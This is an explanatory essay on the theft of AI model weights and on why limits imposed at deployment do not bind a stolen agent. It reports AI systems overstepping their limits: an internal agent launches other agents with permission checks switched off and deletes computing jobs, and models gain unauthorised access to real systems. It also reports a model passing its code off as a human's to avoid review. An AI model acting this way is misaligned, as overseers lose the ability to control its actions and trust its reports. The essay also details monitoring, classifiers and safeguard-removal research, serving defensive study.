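# Stolen AI agents: what weight theft means for limits placed on autonomy only at deployment

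## What are model weights, and where can an AI's autonomy be limited?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They encode nearly all of the model's abilities, such as understanding French or writing code. A modern AI model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each weight sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training software gives the network an example, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. At the end, the developer has a file of numbers and a fairly short program that uses them to turn inputs into outputs. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

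Developers now train these models to work as agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, use tools and choose their own actions. Because an agent can do serious damage, developers supervise it, limit its permissions and monitor what it does. Most of those controls are outside the weights file, so someone who steals the file can run the model without them.

### The size of the file and the cost of making it

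The leading US developers do not publish how many weights their models have, so there are no official file sizes. A model's size can be roughly estimated by multiplying its number of weights by the bytes each one takes up, usually one or two. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released for anyone to download in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a paperback. A ten-gigabit connection, which is ordinary in a data centre, can transfer that much in about 27 minutes. If a frontier model is five times larger, copying it takes a little over two hours.

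The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model takes far fewer chips. About twenty with 100 gigabytes of memory each can hold a two-terabyte file of weights, though more are needed for working space and to serve many users at once.

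So a thief who copies the file skips almost the whole bill. Developers know this, and they guard weights separately from the way they guard use. When Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, described its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it put safeguards on use in one category and security for the weights in another. The security category included caps on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive steps. (RAND, a US research organisation, grades such security on a five-level scale, from stopping amateurs to plausibly stopping the most capable states.)

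### What agent training adds, and what the scaffold adds

In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text and other data. Post-training then shapes it for use. One post-training method, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for good outputs and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues explain that for mathematics and code, the reward can depend on whether the answer is verifiably right.

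Agent training applies reinforcement learning to long tasks. The developer sets up a practice environment, say a copy of a software project with a known fault, and lets the model work on it for dozens or hundreds of steps. An automatic check then tests whether the fault is gone. In its simplest form, the update after one attempt looks like this:

change in w = η × (R − b) × Σ ∇ log p(action | everything the model has seen so far)

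Here w stands for the weights and η for a small step size. R is the reward (1 if the check passes, 0 if it fails), and b is the average reward over many attempts. The sum runs over every action in the attempt, and p is the probability the model gave to each one. If an attempt scores above average, the update makes all of its actions more likely next time, and if it scores below average, the update makes them less likely. Over many attempts the model gets better at planning, using tools and recovering from its own mistakes, without anyone writing rules for these skills. The formula changes only w, so whatever the model learns in agent training goes into the same file as everything else it has learned.

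An agent also needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A language model on its own only turns text into more text.

An agent might be given several hours to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and to fix it. The scaffold sends the model the bug report and a list of available tools. The model outputs a command to search the payment logs. The scaffold runs the command, appends the result to the text and sends everything back. The model finds that the double charges follow network timeouts, infers that the shop's software may be retrying payments that had already gone through, and writes a small test that reproduces the fault. Its first repair makes the test pass but breaks refunds. When the scaffold returns the error, the model undoes the change and tries something else. After two hours, the text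 is too long for the model to handle at once, so it writes a note of what it has ruled out, which the scaffold saves and supplies later. Finally, the model runs the full set of tests and reports back.

The scaffold provided a terminal, a notebook and a loop, while the weights provided the judgement about where to look, when to distrust a passing test and when to give up on an idea. In the same scaffold, a model without agent training may well repeat the same failed repair or announce success after the first attempt.

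The balance between scaffold and weights seems to be moving towards the weights. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, that earlier Claude models struggled with the video game Pokémon FireRed even with extra helper tools in the scaffold, while Fable 5 finished it from screenshots with a minimal scaffold. In another game, a notes file improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. These are Anthropic's own tests on games, published to promote a product, so the exact ratio deserves little confidence. But the pattern is what one would expect if training teaches a model to make better use of the same notes file.

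The tasks have also grown longer. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the best systems succeeded only half the time on software tasks of just over two hours. By June, Anthropic was describing over a week of largely autonomous genomics research by Mythos 5. A benchmark and a showcase measure different things, but the trend toward longer tasks is clear enough.

### Withholding autonomy in training or in use

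A developer who wants to limit an AI's autonomy can act at training time or at deployment time.

A developer can limit autonomy during training by leaving out agent training. The model may still explain code or draft a fix when asked, but it doesn't learn to complete long tasks on its own. Because the weights lack this ability, every copy of them does too. The drawback is that even trustworthy customers don't get a capable agent.

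When a developer limits autonomy at deployment, the model has already learned to work autonomously for long periods, and the developer then restricts what it can do. Deployment here includes a company running a model for its own staff as well as selling it to the public. Companies prefer this approach because it is flexible. With a single model, a developer can loosen a restriction for a hospital, tighten it for an anonymous account, and revise both a week later.

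Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests or to ask before acting. Unlike limits added at deployment, these safeguards are part of the weights, but the model keeps the underlying ability and further training can remove them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, mentions a "helpful only" version that exists during training and has no safeguards. A thief who stole that version would not need to retrain it.

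According to the same document, Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour internal review. It published the system card on April 7 and decided against general release. The public had no access to the model during those six weeks, but the weights already existed. Holding back a release does not by itself prevent someone from stealing the weights.

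### The deployment limits in use

Some deployment limits restrict what an agent may do. With human approval, the scaffold stops before a consequential step, such as deleting files or sending money, and waits for a person to agree. Permissions fix in advance which folders, accounts and commands the agent can use. Both depend on the surrounding software staying as its designers intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a
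post about the company's report on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes how an agent inside Anthropic, following outdated instructions, started other agents with permission checks switched off. No monitoring covered these agents, and the company found out only because one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Agents also sometimes resist review. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists as a shortcoming a case in which the model tried to pass its code off as a human's to avoid a second review.

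Network isolation means running the agent on machines with no route to the internet, or a route only to approved addresses. It works when configured correctly. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a mistake in an outside company's test environment let Claude models reach the internet, and in three incidents they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, so preventing such access depended heavily on the isolation.

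Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen what users send to a model and what it sends back. Anthropic says Fable 5's cybersecurity screening has two stages. A small detector monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps determine whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, blocked requests then go to the weaker Opus 4.8. In the company's cybersecurity tests, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

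They are also hard to bypass. Anthropic reports that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one. This is good evidence about people who use the model through Anthropic's servers, but not about anyone who runs it elsewhere.

Monitoring is meant to catch misuse that isn't visible in any single request. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its most capable models for this purpose. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted over roughly nine months, from cyberattacks and scams to biological misuse. Coverage of Anthropic's internal traffic is patchier. ai.rud.is lists sampling rates ranging from 100% of the output in one category of agent work to 0.02% of miscellaneous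 use.

Finally, a developer can decide who gets to use the model. Identity checks admit vetted organisations, and account bans shut out customers who break the rules. These controls can be too crude to exclude only the intended users. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The suspension clearly shows a developer's control over the authorised copy, since Anthropic turned off a model that it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

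A smaller incident shows how far that control reaches. According to ai.rud.is, in April 2026 contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. The key gave them access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it. It could do so because the contractors had access to the model but not its weights, so every request still had to pass through systems that Anthropic controlled.

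### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic launched two products, one for the public and one for a small group of partners. They show how much of a model's restraint can lie outside its weights. Anthropic states in the system card that Fable 5 has "the same underlying model weights as Mythos 5", with additional safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The launch post likewise describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with safeguards lifted in some areas.

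| At launch | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One shared set | The same set |
| Users | General public | Partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders of critical software |
| Cybersecurity requests | Classifiers divert them to Opus 4.8 | The model answers them itself |
| Biology and chemistry requests | Most go to Opus 4.8 | Direct answers planned for selected researchers |
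| Traffic records | Anthropic keeps them for 30 days | The same |

The planned programme for biologists was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but leave the cybersecurity ones on, again without a separate model, which makes the modular design especially clear. Anthropic released version 5.1 in September as two configurations of one model, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, describes the two as still the same underlying model. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical work now apply through verification programmes.

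The two products differ greatly for a legitimate customer, and Anthropic enforces that difference with some success. But the difference doesn't exist for someone who copies the weights, because both products use the same set. In the system card, Anthropic judges that a highly sophisticated, well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of reaching Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It adds that it does not currently believe such states are prioritising the attempt.

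Approval prompts, permissions, isolated networks, classifiers, monitors, identity checks and bans all apply to the copy of the model that the developer or its customers run, so they don't limit a copy that somebody else runs.

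## Which limits on an agent survive the theft of its weights?

The case against relying on deployment limits depends on where each part of an agent is. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Agent training writes the skills of an agent, such as planning, using tools and recovering from errors, into the weights.
2. A complete copy of the weights has the same skills as the original on any suitable hardware, whoever owns it.
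3. Deployment limits work through the software, machines and staff around the weights.
4. A thief supplies different software, machines and staff, and decides what limits they impose.
5. So the developer's deployment limits have no hold on the stolen copy.
6. Trained-in safeguards do come with the weights, but a thief can remove them cheaply with further training.
7. So a thief who takes an agent-trained model can run it as an agent, under whatever limits the thief likes or none.

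Steps 1 to 5 follow almost directly from how today's models work, but step 6 needs empirical evidence. Researchers who want a model's limits to survive theft try to defeat one of three steps. Data filtering keeps some abilities out of the weights (step 1), hardware protection stops a copy from running elsewhere (step 2), and tamper-resistant training makes safeguards harder to remove (step 6).

Bengio and colleagues write that if someone steals the private weights of a closed model, the risks resemble those of an open-weight model, possibly without any of the mitigations. A thief also lacks a company's reputational, legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

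### Deployment limits after a theft

| Limit | Where the developer enforces it | Who controls that place after a theft | What remains for the stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | The scaffold, which waits for a person to agree | The thief | The model may still ask out of habit, but the thief's software can always answer yes |
| Permissions | The accounts and folders the agent works in | The thief | Whatever the thief sets up to protect their own files |
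| Network isolation | The network around the agent's machines | The thief | Nothing, unless the thief wants to hide or contain the agent |
| Classifiers | Separate models on the developer's servers | The thief, who need not run any | Nothing |
| Monitoring | The developer's logs and analysts | The thief | No view from inside, though victims may notice what the agent does to them |
| Identity checks and bans | The developer's account system | The thief, who decides who may use the copy | Nothing |
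| Updates and withdrawal | The developer's servers | The thief | Nothing: the copy stays as it was on the day of the theft |

A stolen agent would still have some limits, because thieves have their own reasons to control it. An intelligence service wouldn't want an agent to delete its computing jobs, as one did inside Anthropic, so it would probably restrict the agent's permissions. It might also isolate the network to avoid discovery. But these limits wouldn't protect the thief's targets.

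A developer might also be able to recognise a stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues describe techniques that give a model an identifying behaviour or put a distinctive pattern in its weights, and tests for whether one model descends from another. Making these marks survive modification is still an open problem, and recognising a copy doesn't stop it from running.

Open-weight models show what happens when weights leave the developer's servers. The Next Web's "Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't" gives the example of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai can safeguard the version it hosts, but those safeguards don't apply when someone runs the weights on their own hardware.

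Evaluators sometimes remove such protections on purpose. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK and US government institutes for AI security tested Moonshot AI's newest model in July 2026 and compared it with closed US models. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the institutes tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. A thief would have a closed model in roughly this condition. One set of 41 tasks involved flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The most capable comparison models ran code of their choice on an average of 20 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

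It would be a mistake to conclude that deployment limits are worthless. They still govern the authorised copy, which is the only one that nearly everybody can reach. Hundreds of millions of people can open an account, while very few organisations could steal a frontier model's weights. A simple formula separates the two claims:

expected harm = (1 − d) × A + p × S

The total expected harm is (1 − d)A + pS, where A is the harm people would do through the authorised copy if it had no limits, d is the share of that harm the limits prevent, p is the chance of theft, and S is the harm a stolen copy would do. Suppose A = 100, d = 0.9, p = 0.1 and S = 200. The limits reduce the total from 120 to 30, so they are worth having. But 20 of the remaining 30 comes from the stolen copy, and even perfect limits (d = 1) would not reduce that 20.

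The formula slightly understates the value of deployment limits, because they can also lower p. An agent that works inside the developer's network is a possible route to the weights, so restricting and monitoring it helps protect them. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts, lists AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure among the threats that most need study.

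### How cheaply further training removes safeguards

Some safeguards are trained into the model, such as refusing a request or asking before a risky action. The best evidence on how long these last comes from open-weight models, because a researcher who downloads one is in nearly the same position as a thief with a closed model. Both can retrain the model, and the developer can't intervene.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights in nine ways. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing help. They counted only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because an attack that wrecks the model is of little use. All 21 models ended above 0.74. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had weak safeguards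 to begin with, went from 0.64 to 0.90.

Larger models did no better. After training on only 64 examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, and the 8-billion-weight version of Llama-3 scored 0.83. Even training on harmless material raised the scores somewhat, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents can unintentionally weaken the safeguards.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports the probability that a reply to a harmful request opens with a refusal, for five models. Before harmful fine-tuning (further training on selected data), this probability ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. Afterwards it ranged from 0.03 to 0.07. A defence called SafeHold recovered 63% to 83% of the loss. However, SafeHold is applied during fine-tuning, so it suits a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, but a thief would leave it out.

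These results support step 6, with some reservations. Frontier models have far more than 70 billion weights, and CTC Sentinel's *Guardrails Under Test* describes one common technique for removing refusals as uncertain at frontier scale, where it often degrades the model. The experiments also measured refusals in single answers, which differ from an agent's habit of pausing for confirmation halfway through a long task. But that habit is also trained in after the model has acquired its broad knowledge, and there is no obvious reason why it should be harder to remove.

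Removing a model's safeguards exposes the abilities it has, which may not be very dangerous. OpenAI took this view when it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it accepts that malicious users could modify the weights and argues that a developer should test for this before release. To run such a test, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, including agent training on hacking challenges (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for "High" capability. This was reassuring because gpt-oss had limited abilities even without its refusals. The same reassurance does not apply to a stolen frontier model, which would be stolen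 for its abilities.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers could try to make the safeguards harder to remove. One approach, TAR, simulates an attacker during safety training. It repeatedly fine-tunes the model on harmful material, measures how much of the bad behaviour returns, and adjusts the weights so that the next simulated attack restores less of it. Another approach, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity whenever it processes a harmful topic, so that the attacker has nothing coherent to recover.

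In published tests, some of these defences have withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attacked them, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. Hossain and colleagues' own tests suggest that the published figures were so optimistic because the attacks were too weak. They applied seven defences to three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, then attacked the defended models. A defence called TAR lowered the average harmfulness score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.85 to 0.79 and made no difference to the other two models. A tuned version of another defence, Booster, cut the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack, but against the full-strength attack, every version of Booster they tested left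 the score at 0.82 or higher.

Resistance to tampering can also make a model less capable. The TAR model that its inventors published scores about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the same model without the defence. Part of that drop comes from answers in the wrong format, but most of it comes from wrong answers. Two other defences pushed Llama models below 0.10, about the score expected from guessing, and the attacked models still gave harmful answers. No developer would sell a model that had lost so much capability, and a thief would have little reason to steal it.

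### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, whereas data filtering tries to keep it out from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering with "biothreat proxy" knowledge, facts about dangerous biology that are harmless enough to study openly. Their filter sends documents containing two or more technical terms from a blocklist to a small classifier, which decides whether to remove them. Filtering takes less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches, about 8% of those in the main training stage.

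The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, and no better than chance on biothreat questions without answer choices. To simulate an attack, the researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted this training. Bengio and colleagues cite this work to support the claim that filtering can be ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences that developers add after training.

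Even a tenfold increase may leave the attack inexpensive. It took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost perhaps a hundred dollars to rent. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, and note that the biology and other hazard-related material they drew on, together with its tests, cost over $200,000 to make. That might stop an amateur, but a state with its own biologists could easily afford it.

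More seriously, the filtered models answered the biothreat questions well without any retraining when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a relevant abstract. The filter had removed the facts, but the models could still use facts they were given. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the supplied text. They point out that a person with a search tool could look up the same text directly, so the model may add little. That is a reasonable reply for a chatbot, but it is weaker for an agent, which can search for days, compare what it finds and act on it.

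Later experiments have made filtering more precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing by a factor of only about 30. Catching up with an unfiltered model also took 13 times as much medical text for the word-filtered model as for one whose knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after training.

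Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Their model with about a billion weights needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after document filtering alone. The advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times at the smallest to 20 times at the largest. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the original training text.

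One filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens while another withstood about 300 million, probably because the researchers measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles in general, which may improve quickly once it picks up their vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of particular facts, which a model can't get from style. A weapons programme needs particular facts, so the larger figure seems more relevant, though it comes from a single subject and a single size of model.

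*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) instead concentrates the unwanted knowledge in one part of the model so that the developer can remove it. For biology and military topics, this gave a better trade-off than filtering between forgetting the target knowledge and keeping everything else, but made training less efficient.

### Could a developer filter out autonomy?

Nobody in these experiments tried to filter out an agent's skills, so whether filtering would work on them is a matter of judgement. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of its documents, and fails for general tendencies such as toxic language. If so, autonomy looks like a poor candidate for filtering. It depends on skills such as breaking a job into parts, reading an error message and noticing that a plan has failed, which appear in programming forums, repair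 manuals and detective novels. A filter strict enough to remove all of these skills would also remove much of what makes the model useful.

Even a very strict filter on training data might miss too much. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) lists reasoning skills and tool-use habits among the abilities that generalise well beyond their training examples. A model could therefore learn to plan from other data even if its developer deleted every transcript of an agent at work.

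Skipping agent training is more practical than searching billions of training documents for traces of planning and removing them. But the resulting model still has the abilities that agent training builds on, so the protection depends on how hard it is for a thief to add that training.

Filtering training data may have a more modest use for agents. A developer could use it to train a fully autonomous model that knows little about, say, enhancing viruses. A stolen copy would still be a capable agent, and how long it lacked this knowledge would depend mainly on whether the missing material was available to read, because looking things up is something agents do especially well.

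### Tying the weights to hardware

Ordinary encryption protects a weights file on a disk, but the system has to decrypt the weights to run the model. Confidential computing also protects them while the model runs. The processor sets aside an isolated area, encrypts its memory and decrypts the weights only inside it. The developer's system releases the key only after receiving attestation, a signed proof from the hardware that approved code is running in a genuine secure area. Without the key, a copied file is useless. The approved code can also include classifiers and logging, in which case a stolen copy can run only with those limits on.

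*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) identifies Nvidia's H100 as the first graphics processor with this feature. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each identified confidential computing as important for protecting their most capable models, but they also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products. The field still lacks common standards for attestation, and they list the slowdown as something researchers need to measure.

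The main weakness of these systems is the number of components they rely on. Even the most advanced depend on dozens, and according to Gekker and colleagues, a breach of any one can expose the weights. They add that the designers did not build these systems to withstand sustained attacks by highly capable adversaries. Current efforts also focus mostly on the systems that run finished models, although training systems hold equally sensitive material, including partly trained models.

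One proposed defense against the strongest attackers is a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing inside, with no operating system and only a few permitted operations. In one design, the developer writes the weights into memory that can be written only once, and fixed circuits prevent them from reaching the output. If someone tries to open the device, it erases its contents. A thief who broke into every computer around the module could still send it questions but couldn't copy the weights.

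No such device exists to test. Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production, and they report that leading firms estimate 18 months to four years for the tamper resistance alone. Their target is a performance loss of less than 10%. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that AI chips produce a great deal of heat, which a sealed box has to let out without letting an intruder in. Engineers have not yet tested existing anti-tamper techniques extensively on such chips.

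*Model-Native Computing Architecture* describes two other ways to bind weights to hardware: making them work correctly only on a chip with a particular physical fingerprint, and building them permanently into the silicon. Weights built into the silicon would be very hard to copy, but the developer couldn't correct or update them.

Even if the module worked perfectly, a thief could collect its answers and train another model to imitate them, a problem Gekker and colleagues call unsolved for many uses. The module also couldn't protect an agent's weights during training, because training changes the weights after every batch of attempts, while the module accepts them once and only runs them. A new agent's weights would therefore have to exist first in a training cluster, which would need its own protection.

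### What a thief still has to supply

A thief needs hardware to run stolen weights, though far less than training took. According to Forkast, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, which would fill at least sixteen chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each. That is far beyond a home computer, but companies rent out machines of this size. Running more copies at once would take more chips.

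The thief also needs serving software, which loads the weights, spreads them across the chips and handles requests. Free programs do this for open-weight models. But a closed model may have an unusual internal design, and the thief would then have to steal the developer's code too or work out the design from the weights file. Competent engineers could probably work it out, but it might take them a while.

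The thief also needs a scaffold. *OBLIVION* (2026) notes that some of a working agent's skills can be stored outside its weights, in helper programs, saved memories and records of earlier tasks. Someone who took only the weights of a company's accounting agent would get a model that is good at long tasks but knows nothing about that company's accounts. A thief who wanted the model for something else would lose little, especially since newer models such as Fable 5 can work with a minimal scaffold.

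Finally, somebody has to keep the system running and find out what the model is good at, without help from the developer. The stolen copy also goes out of date. A thief who took the original Mythos 5 in June 2026 would have been two versions behind by November. All this could be a serious obstacle for a criminal gang, but a state that can break into a frontier developer probably already has the chips and engineers.

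## How could weights be stolen, and what would it take to stop a state?

Most people who discuss how to stop states from stealing weights use terms that RAND introduced in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and five colleagues. The report lists the ways someone could steal weights, estimates which attackers could use each one, and describes the security needed to stop them.

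### The attackers and their methods

The team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and the rest were national security officials, people from the security industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The team listed a method of attack if they found evidence that someone had used it in the real world, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of those who commented thought the method was new but likely. The final list has 38 methods, which RAND calls attack vectors, in nine categories.

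RAND sorts attackers into five grades of "operational capacity" (OC):

| Grade | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professionals | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months (an insider has fewer resources but much more access) | Up to $1 million |
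| OC4 | Routine state operations | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority state operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion |

The grades describe individual operations rather than the countries that run them. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. So whether a state can steal a particular model depends partly on how badly it wants that model. The budgets also understate what states can do, because an intelligence agency can reuse tools and access it paid for years ago.

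The experts estimated how likely each grade of attacker is to succeed with each method. Their scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives one example from each category.

| Category (number of methods) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Using a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
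| Taking over logins (4) | Tricking staff | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access system (4) | A deliberate backdoor in a security product | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Going around the security system (3) | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Attacks specific to AI (5) | Working out the weights from the model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Reaching a network that has no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
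| Physical access (7) | Getting past guards and locks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromising equipment or services the company buys | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Across all 38 methods, a top-priority state operation scores 5 on 20, a routine state operation on nine, and a gang or insider on two. Amateurs and individual professionals never score 5. Nine methods are realistic only for states (RAND's text gives eight, but its table shows nine). They include armed break-ins, spies on the staff and side-channel attacks, which read secrets from signals such as a machine's power use or radio emissions. A company that has worried only about criminals may have no defence against any of these.

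These scores are estimates of how likely each method is to bring an attacker a step closer to the weights at an average technology company with basic security. Stealing a frontier model would usually take several steps against better defences, so the scores are not the odds of a real theft. But RAND gives good reasons to think the estimates may be too low. States probably have methods that nobody else knows about, and national security experts told the team that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The experts who gave the scores largely agreed about weaker attackers and ordinary hacking, but disagreed much more about states, spies and physical break-ins, where public evidence is scarce.

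Having many possible methods helps the attacker. If ten independent methods each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Eliminating one method only reduces that to 61%. This is why RAND insists that heavy spending on, say, software security can't make up for weak checks on staff.

### The five security levels

RAND (2024) describes a separate level of security meant to stop each grade of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

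| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular software updates, login with more than a password, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Most individual professionals | Weights only on servers, managed encryption keys, logs of every sensitive action, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | A few central storage sites, software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
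| SL4 | Most routine state operations | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, defences against side-channel attacks, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

According to RAND, a system at SL1 to SL4 would "likely" stop the attackers its level is meant for. For SL5, the top level, RAND says only that a system could plausibly be claimed to stop most of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible at the time and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

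The number of layers matters a great deal if the layers are independent. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each one, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. These figures would not hold if a single administrator had access to all eight layers, or if they all depended on a chip with a flaw.

The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2. At the higher levels, they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said weights can't be secure unless that number falls to perhaps a few dozen, while others found such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests partly resolving this by limiting staff to an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights, so that the number of people with access matters less.

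### Why weights are an unusual target

Most trade secrets are small. A training technique may fit in a few lines of code, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to leak it, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later companion to the 2024 report. Weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and an unexpected transfer of that size ought to stand out. Few people need to read the whole file, because most researchers want to run the model or measure something inside it, and an interface can let them do that.

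But a developer can't leave the weights in secure storage, because a model is useful only while it is running. Even confidential computing has to decrypt the weights inside the processor, and Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference that methods for computing on encrypted weights are not yet mature enough for AI at this scale. A popular model also runs on many machines, which answer requests from strangers all day.

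There may be other copies too. During training, developers regularly save the weights so that they can recover from a crash, and researchers want copies to experiment on. Lisa Thiergart said in a May 2025 talk that researchers' own hardware, including laptops, sometimes still held weights (Thiergart, 2025, *Security*). She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit working out how AI developers could reach SL5.

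### How long the file takes to leave

The minimum time for a transfer is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At one gigabit per second, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At one megabit per second, it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days, which gives defenders far more time to notice.

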